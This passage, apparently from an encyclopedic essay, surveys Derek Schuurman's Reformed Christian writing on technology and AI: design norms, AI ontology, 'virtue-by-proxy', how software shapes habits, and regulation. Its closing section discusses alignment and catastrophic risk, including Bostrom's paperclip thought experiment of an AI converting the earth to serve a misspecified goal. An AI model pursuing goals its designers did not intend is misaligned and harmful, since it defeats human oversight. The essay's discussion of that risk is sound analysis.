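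Schuurman and VanderLeest returned to Wolters in their most recent work, the chapter on engineering and technology in *Creation Regained: Disciplinary Perspectives* (2026), a collection that applies Wolters's ideas to subjects from mathematics to music. Calvin University's *Creation Regained* traces the project to a faculty reading group at Redeemer, and Wolters wrote the foreword. Calvin formally established its Center for Faith and Technology in October 2026, according to Calvin University's *Technology and the Reformed Philosophical Tradition*.

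### What reviewers praised and faulted

Reviewers mostly liked the 2013 book. Groothuis thought it left out nothing significant and planned to assign it to students. Steve Bishop, on his blog, called it "Creation Regained upgraded for a computer age". Anderson especially admired the discussion of norms, but complained that Schuurman kept switching between "technology", "computer technology" and "media", and wrote too little about computers. Anderson is largely right, since much of the argument would apply equally well to cars, but Schuurman does define computer technology separately, and his discussions of bugs and open-source software are specific to it.

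VanderLeest found five of the eight norms "a bit light" and suggested adding humility. He admired the treatment of justice and care, where Schuurman discusses surveillance, video games and remote warfare. The 2022 book addresses his criticism more fully, since VanderLeest wrote its chapter on norms. Groothuis said the ethical norm seems to overlap with all the others, although he did not find it redundant. Schuurman likewise says the norms "are not exclusive" and work together.

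The later book drew different criticisms. In his review for Christian Scholar's Review, the theologian Jacob Shatzer saw a tension between Schuurman's warnings about idolatry and VanderLeest's encouragement to pursue technical careers. The distinction between structure and direction resolves the contradiction, because the same work can be a calling for one engineer and an idol for another, but the difference in emphasis remains. Shatzer also doubted that companies could agree on what Brue meant by "play" well enough to use it in design. A neo-Calvinist can reply that norms belong to creation and hold for everyone, but this does not help a company whose managers disagree about them.

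Vivienne Smith (2025) wanted more case studies on current controversies. A reviewer for Reformed Journal found some of the philosophy "nebulous" and welcomed the cases for making it concrete. Daniel's letters partly meet the need for concrete examples by showing ordinary decisions at work, although Schuurman invented the decisions and could choose how they turned out.

### Does the framework guide a design?

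Many of the real cases in the 2022 book are past failures, including IBM's work for Nazi Germany, the walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank. Almost anyone could condemn these without Dooyeweerd's philosophy, so applying it to a decision that a designer has yet to make would be a harder test.

Suppose a team is designing a phone. Under the economic norm, the phone should have a battery that owners can replace, so that they keep it longer, but the team might prefer a thin, sealed case under the aesthetic norm. The list of norms is useful because it helps the team consider waste and beauty as well as cost and speed before settling on a design. It does not tell the team whether to choose the replaceable battery or the sealed case. The book recognises that norms can conflict, as a reviewer on the blog Bob on Books notes, and Schuurman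 wrote in 2017 that norms "do not dictate exactly how to act".

He is more definite about caring for people. In the 2017 article, he says that following the norm of care will mean resisting efforts to automate nursing, child care and care of the elderly. An engineer could turn down a contract on that basis, so here the framework does guide a decision in advance. The engineer would still have to decide whether a machine that lifts patients replaces a nurse's care or protects the nurse from back injury.

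The framework may most strongly influence which projects an engineer takes up. Schuurman's recycling work is a plausible example, although the evidence is his own later account of why it mattered. Once a project is under way, a Christian's design may look no different from anyone else's. Schuurman accepts this, following the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, who wrote that for Christian scholars "difference must be a consequence, not an aim".

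## What Schuurman argues about AI

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), one of his main essays on AI, Schuurman argues that people should work out what AI is and what a human being is (ontological questions) before they decide what AI should do. He posted a draft online in January 2018 with a call for articles, and the journal *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* published the essay in June 2019 with two of the articles submitted in response.

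### What machines are and what people are

Schuurman collected widely differing hopes and fears about AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected people to upload their brains into computers within the century and live forever. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded a religious group to develop and worship a god based on AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race.

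Schuurman traces much of this disagreement to beliefs about reality. People who think the physical world is all there is tend to see the mind as something the brain does, and may conclude that a computer could do it too. Schuurman believes people also have a spiritual side, so he rejects the idea that they are only complex biochemical machines. He expects the resurrection of the body, so he does not regard escaping the body as salvation.

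Schuurman starts with ontology for a practical reason. People are "often captivated by what things can do", he writes, and they talk about machines as if they were human, which raises the status of machines and lowers that of people. Suppose a nursing home is considering a robot companion. A good enough robot will pass if the only question is whether it can hold a conversation, but no improvement will make it a companion if companionship is something only a person can give. Schuurman quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA and came to believe that there are some things people ought not to use computers for.

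The order matters less for some of the other issues he raises. He adapts six questions from Neil Postman, including whose problem AI solves, whom it will hurt and who will gain power from it. He also compares two forecasts about work, either of which a government can prepare for without a theory of the human person. Oxford researchers put 47% of American jobs at risk from computerization, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, thought only 9% of jobs were at high risk of disappearing completely.

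Scott Hawley, a physicist at Belmont University who builds machine learning systems for audio, took up the argument in the same issue. In *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he agrees that it may be valuable to ask what AI is, but sees three obstacles. People use "AI" for anything from a machine with every human mental ability to ordinary statistics given a more appealing name. They also stop using the term once a system works well, as many did with speech recognition on phones. And they can hardly avoid treating machines as human.

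Hawley's evidence for the last point is his own behaviour. He began cheering on a small neural network as it learned to add binary numbers, although he had never felt that way about the equation-solving programs he had written for years. He then rebuilt the network's calculations in a spreadsheet. His enthusiasm faded somewhat, mainly because the work was tedious, but it returned when he showed the program to students two years later. If an expert who has worked through every calculation still feels this way, explaining clearly what machines are may protect people less than Schuurman hopes.

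Hawley also suggests that an ontology of AI may be unnecessary. Researchers could instead study how people and computers interact, or what an AI system does within a larger organisation. He points to Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist who ranks humans above machines to preserve the social order, without claiming that people are made in God's image. Many of her practical conclusions match Christian ones. Schuurman can accept most of this, because his argument depends more on a firm line between people and machines than on a definition of AI.

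### Why a machine cannot be virtuous

Four years later, in *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Schuurman used that line to answer the narrower question of whether AI can have virtues. He defines virtues as habits or dispositions of character that help people live and act well, and reasons that only a morally responsible agent can have them. He takes two conditions for responsibility from Aristotle: the agent must have a choice about what to do and must be aware of doing it.

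Schuurman argues that AI meets neither condition. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until it scores well on a mathematical goal. Once the weights are set, the same input always produces the same output. Many systems add randomness, but it comes from a pseudorandom algorithm, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same point. The system therefore has no choice. He says it also has no more awareness than a spreadsheet, because it is only calculating.

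Schuurman cites a set of rules, drawn up by philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers, under which the people who design, develop or deploy a system are responsible for its foreseeable effects.

### Virtue by proxy

Schuurman then looks for a sense in which software could still behave well. He starts from the idea of a "subject-by-proxy", proposed by Nick Breems, a computer scientist who also draws on Dooyeweerd. In Dooyeweerd's philosophy, only humans can act as subjects in matters such as justice, ethics and faith, but Breems proposed that a program could inherit responsibility from its programmer. The programmer acts responsibly by building a system that will keep following the right norms after she stops working on it.

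Schuurman extends the idea from responsibility to virtue. A programmer who is humble about her mistakes will include thorough error checking. A courteous one might design a self-driving car that gives way politely. Software that detects a user's distress and responds gently imitates empathy, though it feels nothing. Schuurman calls this "virtue-by-proxy" because any virtue belongs to the programmer.

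Modern AI complicates the idea because programmers do not write most of its behaviour by hand. Schuurman considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers use those preferences to train it further. In that case, he says, the virtues are those of the people giving feedback. But these people may disagree, a large model needs a vast number of their judgements, and they can usually say only which answer they prefer, not why.

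Fairness is hard to program too. A bank might want to treat applicants with similar finances alike and also approve the same share of applicants from two neighbourhoods, but it may be unable to do both if the neighbourhoods' incomes differ. Schuurman doubts that software could even approximate courage or magnanimity. He adds that if Aristotle was right that each virtue depends on all the others, a machine cannot imitate just the easy ones. He concludes that the practical use of virtue-by-proxy "will be extremely limited".

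Schuurman's idea is most convincing for a conventional program, where a careful programmer's work is visible in the code. It is less convincing for a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Thousands of people may have influenced such a model, including those who wrote its training text, and none of them chose any particular answer it gives. Schuurman's term is still a useful reminder to ask who shaped a system's behaviour, even when it was not one virtuous programmer.

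### Delegated virtues and machine virtues

Two other writers reached similar conclusions by drawing on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Ximian Xu, a theologian at the University of Edinburgh, closely parallels Schuurman's argument in *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* (2024), without citing him. Xu considers a proposed "Socratic" adviser, an AI system that would question people about their moral reasoning and leave the decision to them. It might point out a contradiction, or warn users who have slept badly that tiredness can distort their judgement of other groups.

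For Aquinas, a virtue is a lasting habit of the soul, and its ultimate end is God. God gives some virtues directly, and human standards cannot measure these. Xu argues that software has no soul in which a habit could form, takes its purposes from its makers and runs on measurable quantities, so it can have only "delegated virtues". This is close to virtue-by-proxy, but Xu is more hopeful than Schuurman about moral advice from machines. Schuurman cites an experiment in which a robot gave people spoken advice about honesty, and the researchers concluded that robots may be unsuitable as moral advisers. That result does not show whether a system that asks questions instead of giving advice would also be unsuitable.

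Mariusz Tabaczek, a philosopher at the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas in Rome, responds briefly to Schuurman in *Virtuous AI?* (2024). He groups virtue-by-proxy with an earlier argument by Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp that AI systems can behave virtuously without being virtuous. Tabaczek himself distinguishes a "thin" definition of virtue from a full one. Under the thin definition, a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition that makes an agent better at using one of its powers. An AI system could have a virtue in this sense. For example, a text editor might qualify if it learned to correct words missing from its original dictionary and kept doing so reliably.

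Aquinas holds that human virtue requires much more, including emotions, a grasp of first principles and a soul directed towards God. Tabaczek therefore proposes separate "machine" virtues. A medical system that reliably recommends suitable treatment for a particular patient might have machine prudence, even though it has no concept of the patient's ultimate good.

Tabaczek's proposal suits trained systems better than Schuurman's because it puts the disposition in the machine, where engineers can test it without tracing it to a virtuous person. But calling a machine "prudent" invites the confusion between people and machines that Schuurman wants to prevent. Tabaczek acknowledges this objection but still defends his terms, and mentions inventing new words only as an alternative.

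### If one does not share Schuurman's view of the person

Schuurman says that anyone writing about AI and virtue relies on philosophical and religious assumptions, and that it is best to state them at the start. Readers who do not share his assumptions can still accept some of his argument.

The part about choice is the weakest. Many philosophers think people can be responsible even if the laws of nature determine everything they do, as long as their actions come from their own reasons. If they are right, showing that a network's outputs are predetermined does not show that the network lacks responsibility. And if an engineer replaced the pseudorandom algorithm with a truly random physical source, such as radioactive decay, the outputs would no longer be predetermined, but nobody would think the system had become responsible.

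The remaining question is awareness. The argument that a computer "is only calculating" will convince readers who already believe that calculation cannot produce a mind. Those who think the brain works by calculation will want to know why a brain's calculations produce awareness and a computer's do not, and Schuurman's comparison with a spreadsheet does not answer them. But a reader can agree with him without believing in a soul. Tabaczek observes that philosophers who identify thoughts with biological processes in the brain would probably also deny that a computer could have a human-like mind.

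The claim that designers and companies are responsible is the easiest to accept. Even someone unsure whether a chatbot is aware can accept it, because the chatbot's makers can compensate a person it has harmed and the chatbot cannot.

Schuurman believes that people are made in God's image. In his 2023 post on ChatGPT, he quotes the Dutch theologian Herman Bavinck, who held that a human being does not *have* the image of God but *is* the image of God. On this view, human worth does not depend on being better than machines at anything, so no advance in AI can threaten it. For the same reason, the doctrine gives no grounds for saying what AI systems will be unable to do.

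### How AI forms its users

The second half of the virtue article depends much less on what AI is. If habits form character, as Aristotle thought, then software that changes people's habits will change their character, whether or not the software is aware of anything. Schuurman cites research on "latent persuasion", in which language models influence people by making some choices more convenient than others. An exercise app may strengthen self-control. A video service that starts the next episode automatically encourages sloth, and social media can encourage envy by showing people the best moments of other people's lives.

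Schuurman compares anonymous posting to the ring of Gyges in Plato's *Republic*, which makes its wearer invisible. Plato used the ring to ask whether people would still act justly if nobody could see them. Schuurman asks whether decent people behave differently when they can post anonymously.

Schuurman borrows the idea of a "liturgical audit" from the philosopher James K. A. Smith. This is a review of the daily routines that train people's desires, and Schuurman wants both users and designers to include AI in it. The computer scientist Fred Brooks preferred "intelligence amplification", in which machines help people think, to artificial intelligence. Schuurman likewise prefers "virtue amplification" to artificial virtue.

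He also sets a limit on this. Christian humility, for example, rests on trust in God's care, and an app that reminded people to behave modestly could not supply that trust. Secular readers can accept the argument about habits without this limit, which makes it the most widely useful part of the article. Designers can also apply it by checking what people do more often after months of using a product.

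### From ChatGPT to Christian education

Schuurman wrote about chatbots in January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His post *ChatGPT and the Rise of AI* (2023) later won a prize for Canadian Christian writing. In the version City Bible Forum republished as *ChatGPT and the rise of technology* (2023), he advises people to avoid too much optimism or pessimism, begin by asking how humans differ from machines, and look for norms for using AI responsibly. He says chatbots should never replace human wisdom, care or companionship.

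In *AI Won't Get Us to Heaven* (Christianity Today, October 2025), Schuurman responds to people who expect AI to bring about a kind of heaven. He criticizes "dataism", the belief that everything, including a person, is really information. "Griefbots" imitate the dead using their old messages, but he argues that such data is only an echo of one part of a life. He also extends to AI his earlier view that the new creation may contain computers, citing Isaiah's vision of trading ships brought into God's service, though he admits he is speculating.

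His argument about education became more urgent. In *AI and a Possible Renaissance for Christian Higher Education*, Schuurman (2025) recalls that the ancient Greeks thought education should form a whole person and train students in virtue. Christian Courier (2026), where Schuurman is a columnist, published a column with nearly the same title in February. The column, almost certainly his, adds that knowledge later came to be valued mainly for getting a job. AI is likely to displace many technical and practical skills, so it may expose the limits of a purely practical education. A longer article, "The Challenges and Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence", appeared in the journal *Christian Higher Education* the same year.

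This strengthens his older case for a liberal arts core, but it does not show that students will enroll. Redeemer lost students partly because families doubted that a liberal arts degree would pay off financially. If AI makes every career less certain, some families may value character more, but others may become less willing to pay for any degree.

### Which statements AI has overtaken

In 2019 Schuurman wrote that optimistic predictions about AI had "consistently fallen short of expectations". That was fair for much of the field's history, but it is no longer true. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress.

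Schuurman's January 2023 judgement that rumours of the end of programming were "likely exaggerated" has also become dated. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers there still direct and review the work, so programming has not ended, but writing code by hand is no longer most of their job. In his later writing on education, Schuurman takes the displacement of technical skills much more seriously.

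The virtue article quotes a well-known description of language models as systems for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language without reference to meaning. "Haphazardly" is wrong for systems that write large working programs, but their abilities do not settle whether they understand what they write.

Hawley warned in 2019 that statements about what AI cannot do might be wrong within six months, and advised theologians to work with engineers. Although Schuurman is an engineer, some of his statements soon became outdated. His claims about responsibility and habits have lasted better because they do not depend on AI remaining weak.

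### Regulation and friction

Schuurman discussed public policy most directly in a conversation with two Calvin colleagues, Katie Good and Philip Johnson, after a documentary about AI. In Calvin University's *Thinking deeply in the age of AI* (June 2026), he says there is a place for regulation, especially because the pursuit of profit can lead companies in harmful directions. Governments already regulate cars, food and medicine. He also mentions his work with AI and Faith, whose members include Muslims, Jews and Christians.

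Schuurman calls the European Union's approach a helpful first model and describes three levels of risk. Lower-risk AI needs less oversight, moderate-risk AI should undergo testing before wide release, and high-risk uses "should not be permitted at all". The last point misdescribes the EU's AI Act of 2024, which permits high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, if companies meet conditions on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act bans a separate category, unacceptable-risk practices, such as rating people on their behaviour and treating them unfairly because of the score (social scoring).

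The mistake matters because Schuurman's description implies that Europe outlawed hiring software altogether. His middle level is closer to what the Act calls high risk. The Act generally requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, which fits his earlier view that it is dishonest to build machines that pretend to be human. It also bans most systems that infer emotions from faces or voices at work or school, which would rule out some of the "empathetic" software he considered in 2023.

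Johnson was less confident that regulation would be enough. He said it often lags behind technology, and that countries would keep competing even if governments restrained companies' pursuit of profit. Schuurman's comparison with cars and medicine does not address competition between countries, since a country that tests its medicines carefully does not usually fear that a rival will gain power by skipping the tests.

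Schuurman told Calvin University that studying is partly "an exercise in friction-maxing", meaning that students should do difficult things themselves to develop the ability to think. Johnson is more specific and tells students which tasks to use AI for and which to do without it. His rule is probably more workable, because some effort teaches nothing. A student learning to design a program, for example, gains little from typing out the same routine code for the tenth time.

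Schuurman had also recently asked his computer science students to take part in a technology fast, the kind of remedy he had recommended in 2017. The fast follows from his argument about habits, since students who spend most of the day at a screen may not notice what they have learned to do there until they stop.

### Alignment and catastrophic risk

Schuurman has written little about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or ought to want. In the ChatGPT post, he defines it as matching a system to "the goals and values of the designers", and gives the example of bias in the training data, including racism. In the virtue article's one paragraph on alignment, he calls it an open area of research and quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. He also mentions the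 philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paper clips and turns the whole earth into them.

Schuurman's denial that AI is a moral agent does not show that Bostrom's imagined machine would be safe, because the machine needs no awareness or moral responsibility to be dangerous. Virtue-by-proxy does little to address this danger either. It assumes that the designer's good intentions carry over to the machine's behavior, and alignment is the problem of making sure that they do. In the Christianity Today essay, Schuurman attributes AI's problems to people misdirecting a good possibility. This explains propaganda better than it explains a system that goes wrong despite everyone's good intentions. His earlier account of software bugs, which he blames on human limits rather than sin, would fit that case, but he does not apply it there.

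In 2019 Schuurman reported Hawking's warning about human extinction, along with Elon Musk's description of AI as "our biggest existential threat". He wrote that such threats "may seem far-fetched" and called job losses the more immediate concern. In 2023 he cautioned against despairing that technology will inevitably threaten humanity. In 2025 he told readers of Christianity Today that no "powerful rogue machine" could derail God's plans. That belief is about how history ends, and it is compatible with terrible harm before then. Schuurman seems to recognise this, since in the 2026 conversation he expressed hope in God and then added that poor decisions can have consequences.

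Schuurman does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe in these essays or the conversation, discuss in any detail how people might control a superintelligent system, or say whether developers should pause.
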